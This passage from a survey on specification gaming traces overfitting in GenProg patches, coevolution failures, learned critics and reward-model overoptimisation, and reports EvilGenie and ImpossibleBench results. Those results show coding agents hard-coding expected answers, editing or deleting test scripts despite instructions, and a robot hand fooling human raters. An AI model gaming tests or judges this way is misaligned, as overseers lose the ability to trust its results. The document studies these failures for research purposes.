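Qi and colleagues tried this by fixing the testing code, adding tests that exposed the bad patches, and rerunning GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none. In terms of Weimer's formula, improving the tests showed that the technique was also a limit.

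One of the two reasons they suggest is that GenProg can only rearrange statements that the program already contains, and often no rearrangement is correct. SPR, another tool from their laboratory, could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches.

The other reason is that most of the defects had only one failing test. A variant either passes it or doesn't, so fitness doesn't increase as variants get closer to passing, and evolution has little advantage over random search. RSRepair had reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. Evolution also contributed little to GenProg's bad patches, because deletions are easy to find by chance and any search that accepts every variant that passes the tests will accept them.

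Also in 2015, Edward Smith, Earl Barr, Claire Le Goues and Yuriy Brun measured the same problem with held-out tests in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* They ran repair tools, including GenProg, on small programs written by students, each with two independent sets of tests. The tools could use only one set, and the researchers scored the patches on the other. The tools were unlikely to increase the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break some as to fix some.

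Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, which means fitting the examples used in a search instead of the general task. Test sets that covered more of these small programs' behaviour led to better patches. The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse.

Le Goues had been one of GenProg's original developers, so this study was partly the GenProg group's own answer to the problem. She and her coauthors measured overfitting and didn't defend the old success rates. Qi and colleagues also reported that the benchmark's maintainers knew about the errors in the testing code and were working to correct them.

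### What changed in program repair

Repair researchers adopted the distinction between plausible and correct patches, and their papers now commonly report the number of each. They usually judge correctness by comparing a patch with the one the program's developers wrote, or by running tests that the tool didn't use.

Human reviewers may not catch a wrong patch unless they are asked to check whether it is correct. A study before 2015 asked programmers to work with GenProg's patches and found that they could maintain them as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that there is no sign that anyone in that study noticed the patches were wrong. A patch that mostly deletes code may well be easy to maintain even if it is wrong.

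Researchers also looked for information beyond the tests. Prophet, from the same MIT laboratory, learned what correct patches tend to look like from a large collection of human fixes, and tried the most promising candidates first. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. Other researchers restricted their tools to one kind of bug, such as division by zero, where a general rule defines what a correct repair must do. One tool in Weimer's 2013 survey evolved the tests along with the programs.

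The lecture slides *Repairing Automated Repair* (2023) also cover this lesson. They introduce the subject with the cobra effect, named after a story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

### Coding agents that can read the tests

Language models now write and repair programs as agents that can open files, run commands and retry after a failure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how often these agents cheat. It describes GenProg's empty list as perhaps the first recorded reward hacking in programming, although Lenat had published the story of H59 thirty years before Weimer's keynote.

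EvilGenie has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent works for up to ten minutes in a folder where it can read and edit the problem, a file for its solution, the tests and the script that runs them. Without telling the agent, the researchers hold back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.

In nine of the problems, the tests are themselves defective. Most of these nine have several valid answers but tests that accept only one. Gabor and colleagues call them ambiguous and count them separately, because passing may be nearly impossible without cheating. They tested three companies' coding agents:

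| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *145 ordinary problems* | | | |
| Correct and legitimate | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Hard-coded the expected answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the testing files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a shortcut that isn't a general solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
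| *9 ambiguous problems* | | | |
| Hard-coded the expected answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Hard-coding means writing the expected answers into the program or reading them from the test file. A typical shortcut solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually the right answer. The researchers consider shortcuts undesirable but not clear reward hacking, since a shortcut may be the agent's best effort.

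Gemini's deletions resemble GenProg's missing answer file but had a different effect. The agent deleted the script after its correct solution had passed, probably because it had been trained to clean up its own test files.

Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro, in one common setup and found no clear trend over time across all of them. Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat at all on the ordinary problems. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may now cheat mainly on harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on longer and more complex tasks, compared with 0.7% for the same model on EvilGenie's ordinary problems.

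*ImpossibleBench*, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, detects cheating without anyone having to judge each solution. They altered tests from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, so that the tests contradict the task or one another. An honest solution can't pass, so every pass is a hack. The method misses failed attempts to cheat, several of which Gabor and colleagues found. In three runs, Claude hard-coded only some of the answers and still failed the visible tests.

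Gabor and colleagues report that, with a full set of tools, GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of the impossible LiveCodeBench problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%. On EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, the rates were 44% and 33%, though the exact percentages mean little because there were only nine such problems. They suggest that models hard-code an answer more readily when it is valid but arbitrary than when it is wrong.

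### Old checks and new problems

Several of the checks on coding agents come from practices that repair researchers already used. Held-out tests work much as they did for Smith's group and have the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 produced seven solutions to ordinary problems that passed the visible tests by hard-coding or a shortcut. The held-out tests caught four but missed the other three because both sets of tests had the same gaps. The held-out tests also rejected two legitimate solutions.

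Reading the code worked better. Gabor and colleagues gave a language model each problem and solution and had it judge whether the solution was legitimate, then people reviewed the suspicious cases. On ordinary problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and had no known misses. This method automates much of the patch review that Qi and colleagues did by hand. But there were only 12 real cases to find, and contest solutions are short. *ImpossibleBench* found that such judges did much worse on SWE-bench, where the programs are larger.

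A coding agent can also cheat in ways that GenProg couldn't. GenProg never saw the tests, only the resulting score, and it could only copy statements already in the program, so it would have needed great luck to produce a table of expected answers. An agent can open the test file, see that the answer to the third test is 929.0, and write a line that prints it. On SWE-bench, agents have looked up the real fix in later versions of the project that were still stored in its files.

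Lenat's remedy, putting the evaluator where the program can't change it, therefore protects less than it did, because it stops an agent from editing the tests but not from reading them. Hiding the tests prevents direct copying, but a shortcut can still pass if the hidden tests are too similar to the visible ones.

An agent can also receive instructions, whereas GenProg had no way to process an instruction not to delete the answer file. In *ImpossibleBench*, the agents had explicit instructions not to modify the tests, and some modified them anyway. This isn't always clear misconduct, since many of them were correcting a test that was wrong, as a good programmer might.

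An agent's written reasoning can help explain why it changed a test. In the one EvilGenie run where Gemini changed the test script, it wrote in its reasoning that the script handled input and output incorrectly. Its edits also removed the time limit, so the researchers counted the run as reward hacking. The solution was correct and passed the original script.

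## Opponents and tests that evolved with the candidates

A fixed set of tests has the same gaps throughout the search, which is how GenProg's faulty patches survived. One possible remedy is coevolution, in which the tests change too. Candidates are scored against other evolving candidates, which can be opponents in a game or test cases for a program. A test case spreads if it exposes a weakness that many programs share.

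Danny Hillis published a well-known early example in 1990. He worked at Thinking Machines, the company where Karl Sims evolved his virtual creatures a few years later.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers at two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Shorter networks are more useful, and mathematicians had competed since 1962 to find the shortest one for 16 numbers.

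Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, first evolved sorting networks against tests that did not evolve. Each network had between 60 and 120 comparisons, and its fitness was the percentage of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly. The population of 65,536 networks lived on a grid and mated with near neighbours for up to 5,000 generations. The best network used 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

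Hillis saw two reasons for this. The search got stuck on fairly good networks that it couldn't improve without first making them worse. And after a few generations almost every network passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists and shared a grid position with one network. The network's score depended on how many of those lists it sorted, and the parasite's score was the number the network failed to sort. If a flawed network became common, parasites that exposed the flaw scored well and multiplied, which lowered the network's fitness and allowed other networks to spread.

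| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 (best known in 1990) | 60 |
| Evolved without parasites | 65 |
| Evolved with parasites | 61 |

Most of the shortest known networks begin with the same 32 comparisons. Hillis started every candidate with them, so the search began with about half of a good network. He wrote that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but reported sizes only for the best networks.

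The result is easy to check. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-number network works. Few later coevolution experiments had such a complete test.

Sorting networks also can't pass a test by outputting an empty list, as GenProg's sorting program did, because a network can only rearrange its numbers. If Hillis had evolved ordinary programs and checked only whether the output was in order, no parasite could have exposed a program that printed nothing. Evolving the test cases helps when they are too few or too regular, but it doesn't fix a faulty rule for marking them.

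### How coevolution goes wrong

In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on its opponents. The score can rise because the candidate has improved or because its opponents have got worse, so a graph of fitness over time does not reliably show progress. Cartlidge's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), reviews the failures that can follow.

Cycling happens when populations keep returning to strategies they had abandoned. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock gives an advantage to paper. Once paper spreads, scissors have the advantage, and then rock does again. Each switch raises the score of the player that makes it, but no player gets better at the game. Populations can also lose useful skills because no current opponent requires them.

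Disengagement happens when one side wins so completely that scores no longer differ within either population. If the tests are so hard that every candidate scores zero, a slightly better candidate leaves no more offspring than a slightly worse one, and both populations drift at random. Rewarding tests for defeating candidates makes disengagement more likely, because the few tests that some candidates can still pass are the most informative but earn the lowest scores and die out.

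Collusion lets both sides earn a steady score without improving. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University called the results mediocre stable states. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players who take turns playing White. If everyone deliberately loses as Black, everyone wins half of their games, just as two equally strong players would if they tried.

In *Co-evolutionary Learning* (1998), Sklar, Blair and Pollack described how this could affect software tutors. A simplified version shows why the obvious rewards fail. A teacher has a weaker and a stronger pupil and can ask them one of three questions.

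| Question | Weaker pupil | Stronger pupil | Reward for wrong answers | Reward for right answers | Reward for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 2 + 3? | right | right | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| What is 17 × 6? | wrong | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What number am I thinking of? | wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding a test for each candidate that fails it favors impossible tests, and rewarding it for each candidate that passes favors trivial ones. To favor useful tests, the reward must depend on differences between the candidates' results.

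Hillis rewarded his parasites, which were evolving tests, when the sorting networks failed them. Sorting limited the harm from this reward because some network can sort any given list, so no test was impossible. A test could still be too hard for every network in the current population.

In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack reproduced these failures in minimal "number games", where each player is just a number, or a small set of numbers, and larger is better. The search uses only wins and losses, but the experimenter can read a player's true quality directly.

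In the simplest game, the larger number wins. If the candidates are 3, 4 and 5 and their opponents are 8, 9 and 10, the populations have disengaged, meaning that every candidate scores zero and a mutation from 5 to 6 wouldn't raise its score. Two evenly matched populations would each win about half of their contests whether their numbers were near 40 or near 90, so a decline in both wouldn't show in the scores alone.

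A game in which each player is a pair of numbers can produce cycling. Suppose two players are compared on the number where their values are closer, and the larger value wins. Take the players P = (2, 9), Q = (6, 8) and R = (3, 6). P beats Q by 9 to 8, and Q beats R by 8 to 6. But P and R are closer on the first number, so R beats P by 3 to 2. Funes and Pujals later analysed two-dimensional games of this kind mathematically in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*.

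Some experiments avoided these traps. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro reported that a backgammon program trained by playing against itself had overtaken one trained on an expert's choice of moves. Sklar and colleagues suggested the dice helped by sometimes letting a weak player beat a strong one and by leading the program into a wide range of positions. Backgammon also has no draws for two players to settle for. Sklar and colleagues thought Sims's contests for a cube had worked because a creature could improve in many small ways, such as growing a slightly longer arm. These explanations came after the results, so they are hypotheses rather than tested rules.

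### Archives and better rewards for tests

One way to prevent forgetting is to keep old opponents. Rosin and Belew (1997) saved the best individual from each generation in a "hall of fame" and scored new candidates against both a sample of these champions and current opponents. This reduces the advantage of a strategy that beats the current population but loses to earlier ones. They tested the method on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, together with two other changes. The first divided the credit for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, so a candidate gained more from beating an opponent that few others could beat. The second chose a varied set of strong opponents for each round of tests.

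An archive takes computing time, and it can gradually turn coevolution back into a fixed test. Suppose a program draws opponents at random, with equal probability, from a current population of 50 and a hall of fame that gains one member per generation. Current opponents make up half of the pool after 50 generations but only about 5% after 1,000. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots, made this objection in 1998.

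Other researchers changed the reward for tests. Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, evolved rules for cellular automata, rows of cells that update themselves by looking at their neighbours. The rule had to determine whether a starting row of zeros and ones contained more ones. Rows with nearly equal numbers of each are the hardest to classify, so tests rewarded only for causing errors would crowd towards 50%. Juillé and Pollack therefore also rewarded tests for being easy. In a later version by Ludo Pagie and colleagues, a row with a fraction $d$ of ones earns

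$$\Phi = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the rule classifies it correctly}\\ \left|d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

A row with 52% ones scores 0.02 if the rule gets it wrong, while a row with 70% ones scores 0.2, so the highest-scoring test is the easiest one that the rule still gets wrong. Juillé and Pollack's rules clearly beat the best previously known, but their method depends on knowing beforehand what makes a test hard.

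Rosin proposed taking a little fitness away from any parasite that beat every opponent, which requires no such knowledge. Cartlidge objected that a parasite would still do best by beating almost every opponent. He and Seth Bullock instead gave the highest fitness to parasites that won only a moderate share of their contests. In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), they found that this could help in a simple model and in the evolution of sorting networks.

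Ficici and Pollack added a third population in 1998. Their tests earned fitness for being hard for one population of candidates, the hostile one, and easy for another, the friendly one. Tests that were impossible or trivial for both populations therefore scored poorly. This algorithm implements the last column of the teacher's table.

Pareto coevolution, developed around 2001 by Ficici and Pollack and by Jason Noble and Richard Watson, treats each opponent as a separate objective instead of adding up wins. It discards a candidate only if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Suppose A beats opponents 1 and 2, B beats only opponent 1, and C beats only opponent 3. Selection on total wins ranks B and C equally, since each has one win. Pareto coevolution discards B, because A beats the same opponent and one more, and keeps C, because no other candidate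 beats opponent 3.

With many opponents, however, most candidates may be best at something, so the set of survivors can grow very large and hardly change. It may also be unclear which survivor to use in the end.

None of this was a general solution. In 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically against mediocre stable states, and Lehre and Lin's *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) still lists disengagement among the problems of coevolutionary algorithms.

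### PAIRED and the agent that got easier tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the teacher's problem when they trained one agent to design environments for another. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues wanted an agent that could find its way through unfamiliar mazes. A second agent, the adversary, placed the start, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. When the adversary's reward was the first agent's failure, it could earn the maximum by walling off the goal.

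Dennis and colleagues added a third agent, the antagonist, which attempted the same mazes as the agent they wanted to train, the protagonist. They rewarded the adversary for the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

This method was called PAIRED. In decision theory, regret is the gap between what someone achieved and the best they could have achieved, and PAIRED used the antagonist's score to estimate that best result. If the goal was unreachable, both agents scored zero and the adversary got no reward. Agents also scored higher for solving a maze quickly, so the adversary's reward was often highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist failed and the antagonist solved.

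The mazes became gradually more complex during training. On an unseen, hand-designed labyrinth, protagonists trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against a purely hostile adversary and none for those trained on random layouts. On another maze, the PAIRED protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. In a separate experiment, adversaries pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the hostile adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, which coevolution researchers would have recognised as disengagement.

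PAIRED's structure is close to that of Ficici and Pollack's three populations, with the antagonist in the friendly role. Dennis and colleagues probably arrived at the idea independently, since none of the 53 works they cite is by Hillis, Rosin, Ficici, Pollack or Watson. They did know some evolutionary research, and compared PAIRED with an approximation of POET, a system by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and others that generates terrain for simulated walkers. They also cite Nick Jakobi's 1997 paper on minimal simulations as a source for domain randomisation, so at least some deep learning researchers had linked the two by 2020.

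Collusion also appeared. Dharna and colleagues report that Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a robot control task in which the adversary could change the forces on an agent during an episode, and that training failed. The adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart. It pushed the protagonist noticeably harder and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between their scores without producing useful training.

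The researchers never fully established how the adversary recognised its partner. Once the two agents had learned to move differently, it may have told them apart by the situations each got into. In the hopping experiment that Dennis and colleagues published, the adversary observed only the time step, and both agents received the same forces, so it could not treat them differently.

The adversary and antagonist are meant to cooperate to some extent. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up minimising its worst-case regret, assuming the other two act as a single player, and versions that prevented those two from coordinating did worse. The method therefore needs them to cooperate in choosing a task, but not in giving each agent a different task.

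In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues found another failure, this time in a car-racing simulator where the adversary drew the tracks. The early tracks favoured the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million training steps the tracks became much simpler, but the antagonist still did better on them, so the adversary kept earning a reward. After 5 million steps, the protagonist couldn't drive round a simple circular track. This outcome closely resembles a mediocre stable state. Regret is supposed to fall as the protagonist learns, which forces the adversary to find harder tasks, but here the protagonist had stopped learning.

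Mediratta and colleagues had the protagonist imitate the antagonist as well as learn from its own reward. They also rewarded the agents for acting less predictably, because the adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs. In another version, they replaced the trained adversary with random edits to existing levels and kept the levels with high regret. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat the leading alternatives. Some of those alternatives already stored high-regret levels and mutated them, so they closely resemble Hillis's evolving test cases combined with an archive.

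### Language models that set their own problems

Developers who train language models on problems with checkable answers need a steady supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose programming tasks and solve them. In one type of task, the model writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program to get the output, and the model then tries to predict that output without running the program. In others, the model tries to find an input that produces a given output, or to work out the program itself.

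The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score a proposed task, Zhao and colleagues have the model attempt it several times and calculate the success rate $p$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1\\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the teacher no reward for impossible or trivial tasks, which rules out both of its bad choices. The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, not for tasks of moderate difficulty, as Zhao and colleagues write. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

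The formula can also give the same score to a task the solver can nearly work out and one it can only guess. A program might perform a long calculation and return only whether the result is odd or even. A solver that guesses will be right about half the time, so the task earns its proposer about 0.5 even if the solver learns nothing from it.

Because the same model plays both roles, it could in principle collude with itself. For any success rate $p$ between 0 and 1, the proposer earns $1-p$ and the solver earns $p$ on average, for a total of 1. A model trained only to maximise this total would gain nothing by proposing harder tasks. Zhao and colleagues' general objective adds the two rewards, with an adjustable weight, but in practice they reward each response only for its own role, so a proposal still earns more if the task is harder.

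They credit the idea behind the proposer's reward to work on environment design by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, whose method of asymmetric self-play Dennis and colleagues also cite. In that method, one agent sets a task for another by performing it first, so the task is guaranteed to be possible. The acknowledged source of the reward is therefore reinforcement learning research, although coevolution researchers had worked on the same problem in the 1990s.

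In follow-up work, researchers have begun to look for some of the old failures. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines Zhao and colleagues' system using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It covers how the difficulty of the proposed questions changes during training, whether the model's outputs become less varied, and whether the model would learn more from easier questions.

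As in any coevolution, the solver's success rate on its own tasks can't show whether it is improving, because the tasks change with it. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested their models on mathematics and programming benchmarks written by other people. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics, although they had trained only on programming tasks they had generated themselves. Gains of that size are good evidence that the two roles had not settled into a mediocre stable state.

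## Human judges and the models trained to replace them

A computer can check whether a network sorts numbers correctly, but nobody has written a reliable formula for a beautiful picture or a pleasant tune. So researchers who wanted to evolve pictures and music asked people to score them. In interactive evolution, the program shows a user the current candidates, and the user picks or rates the ones that will become parents.

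A user who looks at every candidate can reject a result that a formula would mistakenly reward, but human judgement is slow. In the 1990s, researchers began training models to predict a user's ratings so that the search could run without the user. Like a formula, these models could score a candidate wrongly, with no user there to reject it.

### Choosing parents by eye

Richard Dawkins popularised the method in 1986 with *The Blind Watchmaker*. His program drew small branching figures called biomorphs, and the user chose which ones would survive and reproduce. Sims (1991) used interactive selection to evolve plants, textures and animations in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, three years before his virtual creatures. Some of his images came from formulas. A formula such as sin(*x* × *y*) sets the brightness of each point in the image, and a mutation changes part of the formula.

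*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers. Applications included lighting design, facial images and hearing-aid fitting, where only the wearer knows how the result sounds.

The main practical obstacle was the judges' fatigue. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, explains that interactive runs must use far fewer candidates and generations than ordinary ones. Music is especially slow to judge because listeners have to hear tunes one at a time. At ten seconds per tune, rating 20 tunes in each of 10 generations takes about 33 minutes, while rating 500 tunes in each of 50 generations would take about 69 hours.

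Human ratings also change during a run. People tend to rate candidates relative to the others on the screen, so a tune that earned 3 out of 5 in one generation may earn 2 in the next because its rivals have improved. Takagi describes a correction that carries one candidate unchanged into the next generation. If its rating falls from 3 to 2, the program adds 1 to every rating in the new generation. Errors build up over many generations, but models trained on the corrected ratings still predicted the user's ratings better. Users may also tire of one kind of image and start to reward anything new.

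Some researchers made judging easier by asking the user to choose between two candidates at a time. Others divided the work among many people, as on Picbreeder, a picture-evolving website that later inspired novelty search. Takagi thought the most promising approach was to learn a model of the user, run a long search against it in the background, and show the user the best results. Even an imperfect model could help, because a person still saw what it had selected.

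### Networks trained on people's taste

Some of the first attempts aimed to replace the human judge entirely. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried five neural network designs that learned a user's preferences from interactive sessions. They wanted to use these networks to evolve pictures like those the user had chosen.

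The networks learned little. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, a chapter written around 2007, Machado, Romero and Manaris (2014) report that the best network had an error of 0.20 on pictures it hadn't seen, compared with 0.24 for random ratings drawn with the right overall frequencies. They add that even an accurate network would probably have led the search back to pictures like those the user had already rated.

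In *GP-Music*, Johanson and Poli (1998) had more success with short tunes. Users first rated tunes in runs of 10 generations of 20 candidates, and a neural network learned from their ratings. With this "auto rater", the program could run for up to 50 generations of 500 candidates. The best tunes from these runs were pleasant but generally not as nice as those that users had bred themselves, although the program searched up to 125 times as many candidates.

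Other musical critics did worse. GenJam, a program by John Biles that learned to improvise jazz, relied on a human mentor's ratings. In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) tried to reduce the mentor's work with a network trained on earlier sessions, but reported that this failed. Spector and Alpern (1995) evolved programs that answered one phrase of jazz with another. Their critic, as Spector describes it, was a network trained on a small set of Charlie Parker melodies. The network's author did not like the music it scored highly.

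Poor results don't by themselves show that the search exploited the critic. A network that has learned almost nothing, like GenJam's, gives bad guidance even to a weak search. If the search were exploiting the critic, the network's scores would rise over the generations while human ratings of the same tunes stayed flat or fell. Either problem could explain the GP-Music result. Learned critics could also work. In 2007 Bill Manaris and colleagues evolved music using a network trained on statistical patterns in existing pieces, and human listeners found the results pleasing.

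### A critic retrained on what fooled it

Machado and colleagues expected the search to exploit their critic and planned for it. They trained a neural network to distinguish 3,322 paintings by artists such as Monet, Klee and Picasso from 3,500 random pictures made by their own program. The network didn't see the pictures themselves. It received 41 measurements of each, such as its average colour and how well it compressed. It had two outputs, $O_1$ for "painting" and $O_2$ for "made by the program", and the fitness of an evolved picture was

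$$\text{fitness} = 10\left(\frac{1 + O_1 - O_2}{2}\right)^2$$

A picture that the network confidently classed as a painting scored close to 10. In the first run, the best picture counted as a painting by the fourth generation and scored above 9 from the tenth onward. The network had misclassified fewer than 1% of the pictures held back from its training, but within minutes the search found pictures that it misclassified.

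The researchers illustrate the reason with an example in which two measurements describe each picture. Suppose that paintings cluster around (4, 3) and the program's pictures around (6, 4). A network can separate them by classifying every picture with a first value below 5.5 as a painting. It would then classify a picture at (0, 10) as a painting, although that picture resembles neither group. Training would not correct this error, because no training picture is near that point.

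After each run, Machado and colleagues added all 2,500 evolved pictures to the "made by the program" set, retrained the network and started again. Each retraining blocked the old trick, and in each of the eleven runs the search found new pictures that passed as paintings. This suited the researchers, who mainly wanted the program to keep changing its style. Retraining also improved the network somewhat. On 278 pictures that students had bred by hand with the same program, the share mistaken for paintings fell from 18% for the first network to 10% for the eleventh. The share of unfamiliar masterpieces recognised fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%.

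They also trained networks that measured five regions of each picture separately, unlike the network guiding the search. After eleven runs, the networks that measured only whole pictures had significantly more trouble learning to separate the two sets. Those with the regional measurements did not, apparently because the search had not been selecting for pictures that fooled them. A second judge with different inputs may therefore help detect exploits that the first one misses.

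### Optima that existed only in the model

Engineers had the same problem when a slow computer simulation, rather than a person, evaluated the designs. Simulating the airflow around one turbine blade can take hours, and an evolutionary search may need to evaluate thousands of blades. Engineers therefore fit a surrogate model to the designs they have already simulated, as Sylvain Koos's team later did with robot trials.

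Yaochu Jin, Markus Olhofer and Bernhard Sendhoff, who worked for Honda in Germany, first published in 2000 on what happens when a search relies on such a model. Their 2002 paper, *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, used test problems with known best solutions. If the model had a false optimum, a peak that the real function lacked, the search could converge there and return an excellent score.

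A model can mislead a search even if its errors are random and average zero. Suppose that all candidates are equally good, and that the model's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The winner is simply the candidate with the luckiest error:

| Number of candidates | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
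| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

A larger search makes the overestimate worse. Evolution can worsen it further, because the next generation consists mostly of candidates similar to the winner, which often share its error.

Suppose that true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 candidates will appear to be about 3.5 above average, but on average only half of that reflects true quality. If the experimenter takes the model's top ten, measures their true quality and keeps the best, that candidate will be about 2.4 above average instead of 1.8. Measuring all 100 would raise this only to 2.5.

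Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff called this kind of checking evolution control. It takes two forms:

- In individual-based control, the true fitness function scores some candidates in every generation and the model scores the rest. The experimenter can check the candidates that the model rates highest, where overestimates are most likely, or choose them at random.
- In generation-based control, the true function scores everyone in some generations and the model scores everyone in the others. This suits engineers who can run many simulations in parallel.

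In both forms, the new true scores also serve to retrain the model, so it improves in the region that the search has reached. For generation-based control, Jin and colleagues also adjusted the amount of checking to the model's accuracy. They divided the run into cycles of a fixed number of generations. If the model's measured error in cycle $k$ is $E_k$, the number of truly scored generations in the next cycle can be written as

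$$\eta_{k+1} = \eta_{\min} + \left\lfloor \frac{E_k}{E_{\max}}\,(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}) \right\rfloor$$

where $E_{\max}$ is the largest error allowed for and the brackets mean rounding down. With cycles of ten generations, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 9, a model with half the maximum error gets 5 checked generations. Even a model with no measured error still gets one, since it may become wrong when the search moves on.

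Variants soon followed. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) compared four kinds of individual-based control. A stricter variant, pre-selection, produces more offspring than it needs, discards most of them based on the model's predictions, and scores all the survivors with the true function. A false optimum in the model can still waste evaluations, but no candidate becomes a parent because of its predicted score alone.

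### Reward models

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained deep reinforcement learning agents with a learned model of human preferences. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score $r$ that accounted for these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

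If clip A scores 1 more than clip B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Comparisons also avoid the drifting rating scale that was a problem in interactive evolution, because a choice between two clips doesn't depend on what a person would rate a 3 that day. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

Christiano's team kept asking people to compare examples of the agent's latest behaviour and updating the reward model. When they trained the reward model only once, on early behaviour, some agents exploited it. In the video game Pong, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

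Collecting new human judgements doesn't help if the agent can fool the judges too. In a related experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Evolution control assumes that the original fitness measurement is correct, which is more reasonable for an airflow simulation than for a person watching a short video. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides the mess under a rug because its owner judges the room at a glance.

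Developers then applied the method to language models, using the reward model to score written answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far they could trust such a score. Because human ratings were expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

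For reinforcement learning, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. More training data and larger reward models delayed the decline. For illustration, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when $d$ is 2.7 and has vanished by the time $d$ reaches 7.4.

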